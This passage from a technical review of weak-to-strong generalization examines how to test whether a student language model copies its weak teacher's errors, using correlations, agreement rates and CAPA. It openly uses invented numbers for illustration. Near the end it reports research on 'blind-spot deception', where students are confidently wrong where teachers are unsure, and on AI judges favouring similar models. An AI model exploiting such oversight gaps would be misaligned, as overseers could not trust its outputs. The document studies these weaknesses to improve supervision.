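A linear fit that predicts the student's score on each prompt from the human-labelled student's score accounts for about 58% of the variation across prompts, and one that uses the teacher's score accounts for about 49%.

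Tao and Li describe the correlation between the weakly labelled student's scores and the human-labelled student's as moderate. They also compared the weakly labelled student with its teacher to check whether training on weak labels risks making a student imitate the teacher's errors. Its scores correlate less with the teacher's than with the human-labelled student's, so they conclude that it is closer to the human-labelled student and extrapolates beyond imitating its teacher.

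The conclusion about closeness follows from the numbers if "closer" means only that the similarity scores are more strongly correlated. The conclusion about extrapolation also assumes that a student which had picked up the teacher's errors would have shown a higher R² with the teacher than with the human-labelled student. That assumption is doubtful, partly because the two students share a base model and trained on the same pairs.

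Tao and Li don't state which student they used. It was most likely OPT-1.3B, with OPT-125M as the teacher, because the experiments described alongside this one in the appendix mostly use OPT-1.3B. The student's size matters because a larger student would probably write less like the teacher. They also report only one value for each R², without repeating the measurement for other students or other splits of the data.

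In the plots, the axis for the teacher's similarity scores ends at 0.8, while the axes for both students go up to 1.0. If the axis ranges reflect the data, the teacher's best answers were less similar to the preferred answers than the students' best answers were. This would fit with the student being the better writer, but R² doesn't capture this difference, because the formula subtracts each model's average score and uses only the variation around it.

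### Writing style in on-policy reverse distillation

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared students with their weak teachers more directly in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, but they trained the students with a verifier rather than preference labels. A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code. The students were large models that learned to solve maths problems, logic puzzles and programming tasks with some help from smaller ones.

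In on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), the student writes its own answers and the verifier scores them. Ordinary reinforcement learning then calculates an update $g$ for each token the student wrote, making successful answers more likely and unsuccessful ones less so. The teacher is a smaller model that has already gone through such training. OPRD compares its preferences for the next token with those it had before the training, much as DPO's implicit reward compares a model with its reference model. The difference gives a direction $d$, of length one, in which training moved the teacher. OPRD then enlarges the part of the student's update that lies along this direction:

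$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, Park and colleagues' default, that part becomes one and a half times as large, and the rest of the update stays the same. This also happens when the verifier's signal points in the opposite direction to the teacher's, although OPRD phases in that half of the rule. If the verifier provides no signal, $g$ is zero and the teacher adds nothing. The teacher can therefore speed up the student's learning from the verifier, but the student never has to match the teacher.

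Park and colleagues compared OPRD with reinforcement learning alone and with on-policy distillation (OPD), which does train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 38.7% on four sets of competition maths problems, and the 8-billion-parameter student started at 26.0%. The student's average score over five points during training was 51.9% with OPRD and 39.4% with each of the other two methods. These averages include early stages of training, so they reflect how fast the student learned as well as how good it became.

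To measure likeness, Park and colleagues had the maths students write 16 answers to each of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME) at five points in training. They measured 101 features of style in each answer. Most were the relative frequencies of small words, such as connectives, negations, pronouns and articles. The others covered punctuation and the lengths of sentences and paragraphs. They did the same for the weak teacher and for a separate student of the same size trained only by reinforcement learning (the RL-only student).

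Park and colleagues then calculated the energy distance between sets of answers to the same problem, which compares how far apart different models' answers are with how much each model's own answers vary. They subtracted the student's distance to the RL-only student from its distance to the teacher. A positive result means that the student's answers are closer to the RL-only student's than to the teacher's.

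| Training method | After 30 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| OPD (matches the teacher) | +0.135 | −0.190 |
| OPRD | +0.316 | +0.447 |

A second calculation compared average style separately for connectives, modal and negation words, grammatical words, punctuation, and sentence and paragraph structure. In every category, the OPRD student was closer to the RL-only student than to the teacher at all five points, while the OPD student started closer to the RL-only student and ended closer to the teacher.

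This test is more informative than Tao and Li's because it includes the OPD student, whose training explicitly rewards imitating the teacher. The measure shows this student moving towards the teacher, so we know that the measure can detect imitation of style. Tao and Li included no student trained to copy its teacher, so we don't know what R² such a student would have had.

The OPD results also show that being closer to another large student is weak evidence by itself. After 30 updates, even the student that was learning to match the teacher wrote more like the RL-only student than like the teacher, presumably because both students had started from the same model and OPD had not yet changed it much. The change in distance during training is better evidence, and it went in opposite directions under the two methods. However, Park and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 30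 problems rather than repeating the training, so another run could give somewhat different distances.

Style is also a narrow kind of likeness, because a student could use connectives and commas like the RL-only student and still make the teacher's arithmetic mistakes. Park and colleagues give one example of different reasoning. The OPRD student was about to write the result 2016 directly, while the teacher's direction favoured a digit that led to 2016 through an intermediate sum. But they picked this case as an illustration, and both routes were correct.

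The results also do not carry over to preference labels. An OPRD student can depart from its teacher's habits because the verifier rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have favoured them. Tao and Li's student had no verifier to check the weak labels.

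## What can these correlations show, and what can they not?

Tao and Li's two values of R², 0.5789 and 0.4888, almost certainly differ by more than chance, and the student's scores are clearly not a copy of its teacher's, but this doesn't show that the student extrapolates. The same values could occur if the weak labels had no effect on the student's scores, or if the student had learned some of its teacher's habits. In either case, the values wouldn't be evidence of which model writes better answers.

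No later paper seems to have criticised this test, so the analysis below is original, though it relies on points that other researchers have made about evaluations in general. The numbers in its illustrations are invented.

### Testing the difference

The correlations behind the two values are 0.76 and 0.70. With about 11,000 test prompts, their standard errors are roughly 0.004 and 0.005, so the 0.06 gap looks far too large to be due to chance.

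The standard errors alone can't show whether the two correlations differ, because both correlations use the student's scores. If the student happened to answer some prompts unusually well, both correlations would shift, so their errors are not independent. *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), a paper about a free software package for comparing correlations, distinguishes this case from correlations measured in two separate groups. In its fictional example, 291 people take three tests, and scores on an intelligence test correlate at 0.10 with general knowledge and at 0.32 with logic. Testing whether 0.10 and 0.32 differ also requires the correlation between knowledge and logic, which is 0.03. The difference then has a p-value of about 0.006.

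Researchers have proposed many tests for this situation. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, ran simulations of ten of them. Five gave false alarms at the wrong rate even with normally distributed data. The other five performed about equally well, but none of them held up under every kind of non-normal data he tried. One of the ten, which Dunn and Clark published in 1969, has this form:

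$$z = (Z_{sh} - Z_{st})\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2-2c}}, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Here $Z_{sh}$ comes from the correlation between the student and the human-labelled student, $Z_{st}$ comes from the correlation between the student and the weak teacher, and $n$ is the number of prompts. The term $c$ corrects for the overlap and depends on the correlation between the human-labelled student and the teacher, which Tao and Li don't report. Given the other two correlations, the missing correlation must lie between about 0.07 and 0.996. Throughout that range $z$ is at least 10, compared with the usual threshold of 2.

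This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but some may overlap because HH-RLHF prompts can include earlier turns of a conversation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. A correction of that size would still leave $z$ above 3 here.

But more prompts can't make up for having only one trained student. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that randomness in how a model words its answers acts on each prompt separately and averages out, while randomness in training can affect all the answers together. If Tao and Li had retrained the models, both correlations might have moved by more than their standard errors suggest. They could have checked this with the students they trained on five other splits of the data.

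### Correlation leaves out which model is better

The R² between the teacher's and student's scores cannot show whether the student imitates its teacher or outperforms it. Suppose the teacher's answers to four prompts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for similarity to the preferred answer, and the student's score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The student does better on every prompt, but R² is 1 because the gap is always 0.2. A student that answered every prompt with random words would have an R² near 0 without having improved on its teacher.

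With a low R², the student could be better than the teacher, worse, or better on some prompts and worse on others. To learn which, one has to compare the levels of the scores. Miller recommends doing this question by question: subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then average the differences. If $SE_s$ and $SE_t$ are the standard errors of the two models' average scores and $r$ is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the average difference is

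$$SE_{s-t} = \sqrt{SE_s^2 + SE_t^2 - 2\,r\,SE_s\,SE_t}$$

In this formula, a high correlation makes the comparison more precise. With a correlation of 0.70, 11,000 independent prompts and scores that vary equally for both models, the average difference would be accurate to within about 0.015 standard deviations. The scores that Tao and Li plotted would thus have been enough to show precisely whether the student's answers were closer to the preferred ones than the teacher's were. That would at least have compared the two models' performance, though it wouldn't have proved that the student's answers were better, because BLEURT is poorly suited to open questions.

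### Some prompts are easy for every model

Both scores for a prompt measure similarity to the same preferred answer. Most models will write something close to "You're welcome!" when that is the preferred answer, but none will write something close to a long anecdote about a fishing trip. Two models with nothing in common would therefore tend to score high on the same prompts and low on the same prompts.

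Miller expects scores to be positively correlated "even across unrelated models". Wang observed something similar in a very large set of results from tests with right and wrong answers. On a set of 500 maths problems, with around 1,000 answers per model to each problem, models with similar overall accuracy tended to do well and badly on the same problems. Wang cautions that the findings might not carry over to other kinds of evaluation, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is for BLEURT scores of open-ended conversation. An R² of 0.49 is therefore hard to interpret, because two unrelated chatbots might have an R² of 0.1 or 0.45.

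Other research illustrates how much a common cause can inflate a correlation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models used as judges favour models that make the same mistakes. The correlation between a judge's scores and the scored models' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. But accurate models deserve higher scores, and they also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation dropped to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judges did favour similar models, but accuracy accounted for a good part of the original correlation.

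The ease of the prompts can explain why both of Tao and Li's values are fairly high, but not, by itself, why one is higher than the other.

### The two students start out alike

The student and the human-labelled student share a base model and train on the same pairs. The weak and human labels match on 60.6% of those pairs, so in SFT the two students learn to reproduce the same answers to about 30,000 of roughly 50,000 prompts. The weak teacher is a much smaller model trained on the other half of the data. If it was OPT-125M, it shared only the model family with the students at the start.

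Because the two students have so much in common, the weakly supervised student's scores would probably correlate more closely with the human-labelled student's than with the teacher's, whatever it had learned from the weak labels. Goel and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they measured whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, since two models from one developer may be alike because one was trained on the other's outputs or is a further-trained version of it.

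Similar ability may also explain part of the gap in R². In Wang's data, models with similar overall accuracy also behaved alike on individual questions. The two students are close in ability, with gold rewards of 4.84 and 4.63 if they were the OPT-1.3B models, and a teacher with a tenth of the parameters probably scores noticeably lower. If this accounts for the gap, the student resembles the better model more because it is itself better, which is roughly what Tao and Li want to show. But the gap would then be only indirect evidence of a difference in ability that the average scores would show directly.

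The human labels complicate the comparison further. Tao and Li compare the student trained on the teacher's labels with the teacher and with the human-labelled student, both of which learned from human labels, though on different pairs. If training on human labels leaves a recognisable mark on a model's answers, both of those models would have it.

### A student can copy judgement without copying text

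The student never trains on text the teacher wrote, so comparing their text is a poor test of imitation. Suppose the teacher prefers confident answers whether or not they are true. A student that fully adopted this preference would write fluent, confident falsehoods, while the far less able teacher might write confident sentences that barely make sense. Their BLEURT scores would differ on many prompts and R² would be low, even though the student had learned the fault we should worry about.

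The test can't be run with a teacher that produces no answers to correlate with the student's. The teacher in Afzali and colleagues' own method, for example, is a reward model, which outputs only a number. A student could inherit such a teacher's errors as easily as any other's. Detecting them requires comparing the two models' judgments on the same pairs, particularly the pairs that the teacher gets wrong.

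Similarity between the models' texts is relevant because a model's preferences affect what it writes. A student that learned from its teacher to name vegetables instead of replying with questions would do so in its own answers. But the link is indirect, because the two models differ greatly in ability, each has its own way of writing, and the similarity score compares both with a third text.

### Chance in the wording lowers every R²

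At a temperature of 0.7, each score comes from one of many answers that the model might have given. Wang splits the variation in a model's scores $A$ into two parts, where $x$ stands for the question and $\epsilon$ for the random choices made in writing the answer:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

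A model's scores vary partly because its expected score differs between questions, and partly because its score can change when it answers the same question again. Only the differences between questions can produce a correlation with another model, because the randomness in one model's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's.

The variation from random choices is often large. Wang found that at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, random choices tended to cause more of the variation in the differences between pairs of models than the choice of questions did. On a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and random choices more at 0.8, while the total variation stayed about the same.

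So even two sets of answers from the same student would have an R² below 1. If chance accounts for 24% of the variation in its scores, they would have a correlation of 0.76 and an R² of 0.58. Tao and Li found the same R² between the student and the human-labelled student. Without knowing how much the student's scores vary from one attempt to the next, we can't tell whether the two students are only moderately alike or, by this measure, as alike as any two models could be.

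Chance could also create the gap between the two values, even if all three models had the same expected score on every prompt. If those expected scores had a variance of 0.76 across prompts, and chance added 0.24 to the variance of each student's scores but 0.42 to the teacher's, R² would be 0.58 between the students and 0.49 between a student and the teacher. The only difference between the models would be that the teacher's scores are more erratic, which seems quite plausible for a model with 125 million parameters.

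Averaging the scores of several answers per prompt reduces this noise. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, because that changes the behaviour under study. It can also turn chance variation into lasting differences between questions. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. This triples the variance of its expected scores, from 1/12 to 1/4.

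### An example in which the labels have no effect

One can put the ease of the prompts, the shared base model and the noise together in a small illustrative model. Suppose each score is a sum of three independent parts:

$$\text{student} = p + b + e, \qquad \text{human-labelled student} = p + b + e', \qquad \text{teacher} = p + b' + e''$$

The part $p$ depends on the prompt and is the same for every model. The part $b$ belongs to the base model, so the two students share it, while the teacher has its own, $b'$. The last part is chance and differs each time. Let their variances be 0.70, 0.06 and 0.24, which add up to 1 for each model. The correlation between two models is then simply the variance of the parts they share:

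$$R^2_{\text{students}} = (0.70 + 0.06)^2 \approx 0.58, \qquad R^2_{\text{student, teacher}} = 0.70^2 = 0.49$$

These are almost exactly the reported values, yet the model does not include the labels. The student has neither imitated its teacher nor moved away from it. The base model's contribution, 6% of the variance, is enough to produce the whole gap.

The close match is not evidence that this account is true, because three variances could be adjusted to fit only two results. The amount of noise is not extreme, however. Chance contributes a variance of 0.48 to the difference between the student's and teacher's scores, while the two base models contribute 0.12. Wang also usually found that chance contributed more.

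A rather different set of variances fits equally well. Suppose that the student learns something from the weak labels, so it shares a fourth part with its teacher that the human-labelled student lacks, and that the human-labelled student gets a separate part of the same size from its own labels.

| Source of the variation in scores | If labels have no effect | If labels have an effect |
|---|---|---|
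| The prompt | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The base model | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| The labels | 0 | 0.10 |
| Chance in the wording | 0.24 | 0.14 |

In the right-hand column, the students share 0.60 + 0.16 of the variation in their scores, and the student and teacher share 0.60 + 0.10, so the two correlations are again 0.76 and 0.70. A tenth of the variation in this student's scores comes from its teacher, but Tao and Li's test can't distinguish this student from one whose teacher had no influence on its scores.

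### Comparisons that could tell the difference

Other comparisons would separate the two cases. These are the values of R² they would produce in the example:

| Models compared | If labels have no effect | If labels have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Student and human-labelled student | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Student and weak teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Human-labelled student and weak teacher | 0.49 | 0.36 |
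| Student and a second set of its own answers | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Student and a teacher with the same base model | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The comparison between the human-labelled student and the weak teacher would help most, and it would take almost no extra work because Tao and Li already had both sets of scores. The test for dependent correlations also requires this third correlation. The human-labelled student never saw a weak label, so if its R² with the teacher were also 0.49, the weak labels would have made the weak-labelled student no more like the teacher than human labels did. A lower value would mean that the weak labels had made the student more like the teacher. The value could also be higher, perhaps because the teacher and the human-labelled student both learned from human labels. A result of 0.49 would be better evidence against imitation than anything in the paper, although it still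 wouldn't show that the weak-labelled student was better than its teacher.

Tao and Li also trained a student that could make this comparison stricter. Its training labels match the human ones on 60.6% of the pairs, as the weak labels do, but the mismatches are random. If the weakly labelled student correlated more with the teacher than this one did, the amount of error in the labels couldn't be the reason, and the teacher's particular choices would be the likely cause. However, the student trained on random errors had a lower gold reward, 3.91 against 4.84 for the weakly labelled one, and worse answers might lower the correlation by themselves.

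Having the student answer all the prompts a second time would show how high R² can go. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which compares two samples from one model, so any apparent difference must be noise. If the student's two sets of answers had an R² of about 0.58, the human-labelled student would predict the student's scores as well as the student itself does. If they had an R² of 0.9, both reported values would be well below the maximum, and the two students would differ in ways that chance doesn't explain. Comparing the student with a second one, trained from scratch on the same labels, would also include the effect of randomness in training.

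Using a teacher of the student's own size would remove the difference in base models. Tao and Li also did this, using OPT-1.3B to label data for OPT-1.3B. If the R² between that teacher and its student rose to about 0.58, the base model would be the natural explanation for the original gap. If the R² stayed near 0.49, the gap would need another explanation, such as the teacher and student having trained on different halves of the data.

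The student after SFT but before DPO could serve as a baseline. Tao and Li already had this model, since they needed it as the reference for DPO. If R² with the teacher rose during DPO, that would suggest the weak labels were making the student's answers more like the teacher's, much as Park and colleagues saw one of their students drift towards its teacher's style. If R² didn't change, DPO had no visible effect on this kind of likeness. But the teacher also chose the answers for SFT, so some of its influence could already be present before DPO. A student that went through SFT on answers chosen by people would help to separate that earlier influence.

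Comparing the models' answers with each other, instead of with a third text, would also be useful. BLEURT could score the student's answer using the teacher's answer as the reference, and the same could be done for the human-labelled student. Unlike R², this score would reflect when a student repeats the teacher's bad advice about cookie dough in nearly the same words. However, Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice questions partly because existing similarity scores for free text are too sensitive to syntax and style, and they call for better scores.

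Finally, one could remove the effect of the prompts with a partial correlation, the method that Goel and colleagues used to control for accuracy. If $p$ is a measure of how easy each prompt's preferred answer is to match, the correlation that remains between student and teacher is

$$r_{st \cdot p} = \frac{r_{st} - r_{sp}\,r_{tp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sp}^2)(1-r_{tp}^2)}}$$

With a perfect measure of ease, the correlation in the example would fall from 0.70 to 0 if the labels had no effect, and to 0.25 if they had one. The correlation between the two students would fall from 0.76 to 0.20 or 0.40.

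A prompt's ease has to be estimated, for instance from the average score of several models outside the experiment. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes a more systematic method. His statistical model gives each language model its own average and treats the questions as random draws, each of which raises or lowers every model's score. He applied it to six openly available models and 1,497 exam questions. He designed it to compare averages, so using it here would require adding a term for models that share a base. It would also require many outside models. If the estimate of ease is rough, some of the prompts' effect remains in the partial correlation, and student and teacher will still look more alike than they are.

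## Does the student repeat the teacher's mistakes?

A student can outperform its teacher while still repeating many of the teacher's mistakes. Comparing the two models' verdicts on the same items tests for repeated mistakes more directly than the correlation between written answers that Tao and Li used. Burns and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found signs of copied errors in every kind of task they tried, including predicting human preferences. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for students trained with DPO on weak preference labels, and noise in the human labels would make the results hard to interpret.

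### Copying errors and still doing better

Agreement is the share of test items on which student and teacher give the same verdict. It is more useful when split in two. Let $p$ be the teacher's accuracy, $a_r$ the student's agreement with the teacher on items the teacher gets right, and $a_w$ its agreement on items the teacher gets wrong. Then

$$\text{agreement} = p\,a_r + (1-p)\,a_w$$

If there are only two possible verdicts, a student that departs from a wrong one must be right, so

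$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of pairs, and the student repeats 90% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 pairs:

| | Same verdict as the teacher | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right (60 pairs) | 54 right | 6 new errors |
| Teacher wrong (40 pairs) | 26 copied errors | 14 corrections |

The two models agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. The student copies 26 of the teacher's 40 errors, but it corrects the other 14 and makes only 6 new ones, so it is right on 68 pairs and the teacher on 60. With the same 6 new errors, it would still lead as long as it copied fewer than 85% of the teacher's errors. A better teacher is harder to outperform. If the teacher were right on 90 pairs and the student still repeated 90% of its right verdicts, the student would make 9 new errors and would have to correct at least 9 of the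 teacher's 10 errors to match it.

Overall agreement doesn't show which model is better. If the teacher is right on 60 of 100 pairs and the student agrees with it on 80, they disagree on 20. The student would be right on 80 pairs if those disagreements were all corrections, and on 40 if they were all new errors. We can work out the split if we also know the student's accuracy. A student that is right on 68 pairs, 8 more than the teacher, must have made 14 corrections and 6 new errors, because the two add up to 20 and differ by 8.

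Measuring the two models' accuracies requires labels from another source. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the models' outputs alone can't show whether the student beats its teacher, at least when the models predict numbers and the student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels. In the paper's example, the teacher's predictions contain a component that the student can't represent, so the student drops it. If the truth contains that component, the student's mean squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's. If the truth instead contains the component with its sign reversed, the student's error is 3 lower. Each model's predictions are the same in both cases. Language models are not linear learners, but without outside labels, the 20 departures above also can't show whether the student is more accurate than its teacher.

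### How much did the students copy?

When Burns and colleagues simply fine-tuned students on weak labels, the students' agreement with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy. That can only happen if the student shares some of the teacher's errors. A student that agrees on 80% of pairs with a teacher that is right on 60% must share at least 20 errors in every 100 pairs. The pattern held for text classification, chess and reward modelling (predicting which of two answers people preferred).

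Larger students agreed with their teachers less on all three kinds of task. On the text classification tasks, agreement fell especially sharply on items the teacher got wrong. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to learn another model's quirks. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited training data.

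The decline may also partly reflect model size. When there are only two options, copying fewer of the teacher's errors means being right more often where the teacher is wrong, and one would expect a larger model to be right more often whatever labels it was trained on. On preferences, the students barely beat their teachers, so they can have corrected only slightly more errors than they introduced, however often they disagreed with the teacher.

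Imitation also seems to grow during training. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on human labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about five percentage points. Finding that point requires the true labels, so this isn't a usable method, but it suggests that the student learns the teacher's errors later than the general task. If the same happens with DPO, the number of passes over the data matters. Afzali and colleagues trained their students for five passes.

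#### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying with an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping to its own verdict:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the student gives to "yes" on item $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's probability. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from its target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The threshold $t$ for rounding up is set for each batch so that exactly half the items count as "yes", which suits tasks where both answers are equally common.

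The loss is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own answer, with weight $\alpha$ on the student's answer. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3, making it favour "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student still favours "yes". Because the student's answers are unreliable early in training, $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of the run, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

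On 22 text classification datasets, the confidence loss considerably lowered students' agreement with their teachers, mostly because students copied fewer errors. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. This makes sense because the loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether they correct the teacher's errors or introduce new ones.

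These gains do not automatically carry over to preferences. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues got their best results from a different method, extra training on the text of the answers without labels. Le and colleagues have since used the confidence loss as a baseline for reward models trained on weak preference labels. They mainly measure accuracy on preference pairs, which is not enough to determine how many of the teacher's errors a student copied without also knowing how often the two agree.

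### Some errors are easier to copy than others

Two teachers with the same accuracy can pass on very different numbers of errors. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers on a set of science questions. In one version, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly. The student gained little accuracy and agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was right. In another version, they randomly flipped true labels to give the same error rate. Random errors follow no pattern that a student could learn, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

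Burns and colleagues then made copying trivial for a language model by adding the weak label to every prompt as someone's opinion. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it was 4.6%, with an uncertainty of about 11 points, compared with around 80% on the original tasks. So a student that can easily predict its teacher's labels may learn only to do that. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will be very good at predicting what people would say. If so, experiments with small models as teachers would make weak supervision look better than it is.

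Another of their tests put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, and students learned these errors much faster than ordinary weak-model errors. A weak teacher's preference for longer answers could be just as easy to learn, and the student may copy it even while correcting less predictable errors, such as misreadings of individual questions. An average copying rate would hide this difference, so it would help to calculate $a_w$ separately for pairs where the teacher chose the longer answer and pairs where it chose the shorter one.

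### Agreement that accuracy alone produces

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, then on questions with two possible answers they will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of questions. If each were 60% accurate, they would agree on 52%. Raw agreement can therefore rise when both models improve, even if their errors remain unrelated.

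Goel and colleagues start from an existing correction, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. In the example with 100 pairs, the accuracies are 60% and 68%, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.6 \times 0.68 + 0.4 \times 0.32 \approx 0.54$. With an observed agreement of 0.80, $\kappa$ is 0.57.

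Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps this formula but replaces verdicts with probabilities. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up the products over all options, and averages the result over the questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}}^p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions. The expected agreement uses the average probability that each model gives to the right option in place of its accuracy. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would. Using probabilities would help with preferences, where many calls are close. If one model gives an answer 51% and the other gives it 49%, their verdicts are opposite although they hardly differ.

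A positive value still doesn't prove that the student copied the teacher. Some questions mislead most models, and Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. As with the written answers, showing that the weak labels caused the similarity requires a comparison with the human-labelled student.

#### What similarity predicted about gains

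Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study when weak supervision works best. They paired each of four teachers (one to three billion parameters) with each of three students (seven to nine billion). They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the text classification tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, none of which involved preferences. All the students trained with the confidence loss. Before this training, the researchers measured how similar each teacher was to its student.

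Students improved more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this came from differences in ability, since a teacher far more accurate than the untrained student is less similar to it and also has more to teach. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. Improvement is measured from the student's own starting accuracy, not from the teacher's. On average, the students rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the teachers scored 79.2% and the same large models trained on true labels scored 86.3%, so the PGR was about 46%.

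They also split the test items by whether the teacher and the large model trained on true labels were right. Where the teacher was wrong and the large model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the teacher's mistake the other 28.1%. The student probably did worse on items that the large model also got wrong, so $a_w$ over all the teacher's mistakes is probably higher than 28.1%.

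The student was right on 42.2% of the items that the teacher got right and the large model trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge the student gained from the teacher. Some of it may be chance, because a second large model trained on the same true labels would also get some of these items right. But if any of it did come from the teacher, a student that copied less would lose some of the teacher's correct verdicts along with the wrong ones.

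### What counts as a mistake in preference data

Most text classification tasks have right answers, so it is clear when a teacher is wrong. With preferences, the teacher is counted as wrong when it disagrees with a crowd worker, who may have been careless or had unusual taste. A student that disagrees with its teacher may be correcting a mistake, making a new one, or choosing differently between two equally good answers.

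Random errors in the human labels make copying look more common than it is. The table doubles the earlier example to 200 pairs, with a quarter of the human labels wrong at random, and compares the results measured with those labels to the true results. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the earlier rates exactly.

| According to human labels | Pairs | Really both right | Really copied errors | Really corrections | Really new errors |
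|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 108 | 102 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied errors | 52 | 34 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrections | 28 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| New errors | 12 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 136 | 24 | 36 | 4 |

The student repeats 24 of the teacher's 60 actual errors, or 40%. Scored against the crowd workers' labels, it appears to repeat 52 of 80, or 65%, because some of the labels are wrong. On most of the pairs counted as repeated errors, both models are right and the label is wrong. On 9 of the 12 pairs counted as new errors, the student is right and the teacher is wrong. The student's actual accuracy is 86% and the teacher's is 70%, compared with 68% and 60% when scored against the labels.

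Other pairs may have no better answer. Tao and Li took 100 pairs on which the weak and human labels differed and asked GPT-4 ten times which answer was better. On average, it gave 66% of its votes to the answer it chose more often. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give an average majority of 62%, so GPT-4 was probably close to guessing on most of these pairs. On pairs where the two labels matched, the figure was 84%. If a student departs from its teacher on a pair with no better answer, the departure will count as a correction about half the time and as a new error otherwise, depending on the human label.

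If crowd workers share a bias with the teacher, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones, the effect is the opposite and copying is hidden. Learning that bias from the teacher increases the student's $a_r$, not its $a_w$, so the student appears to have learned something good.

### Confident mistakes by preference-trained students

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring copied errors in students trained on weak preference labels. The researchers split HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public preference dataset, into three equal parts each. They trained the teacher on human labels in the first part, had it label the second, and used the third for testing. They trained teachers and students with SFT or reinforcement learning, in four combinations, but did not use DPO.

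They turn each model's probabilities for the two answers into a confidence score $C$ between 0 and 1. The score compares the average log-probability per token, and a score above 0.5 means that the model favours the answer people preferred. They then look at the student's errors and calculate the share that meets both of these conditions for some margin $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{student}} < 0.5 - \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad |C_{\text{teacher}} - 0.5| < \tau$$

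The student is sometimes confidently wrong where the teacher is unsure. Osooli and colleagues call this "blind-spot deception", though their measure detects only confident errors, not intent to deceive. They found more of these errors where the student's scores varied more. The errors were less strongly related to how closely the student's scores followed the teacher's, and they warn that scores that move together may reflect shared errors.

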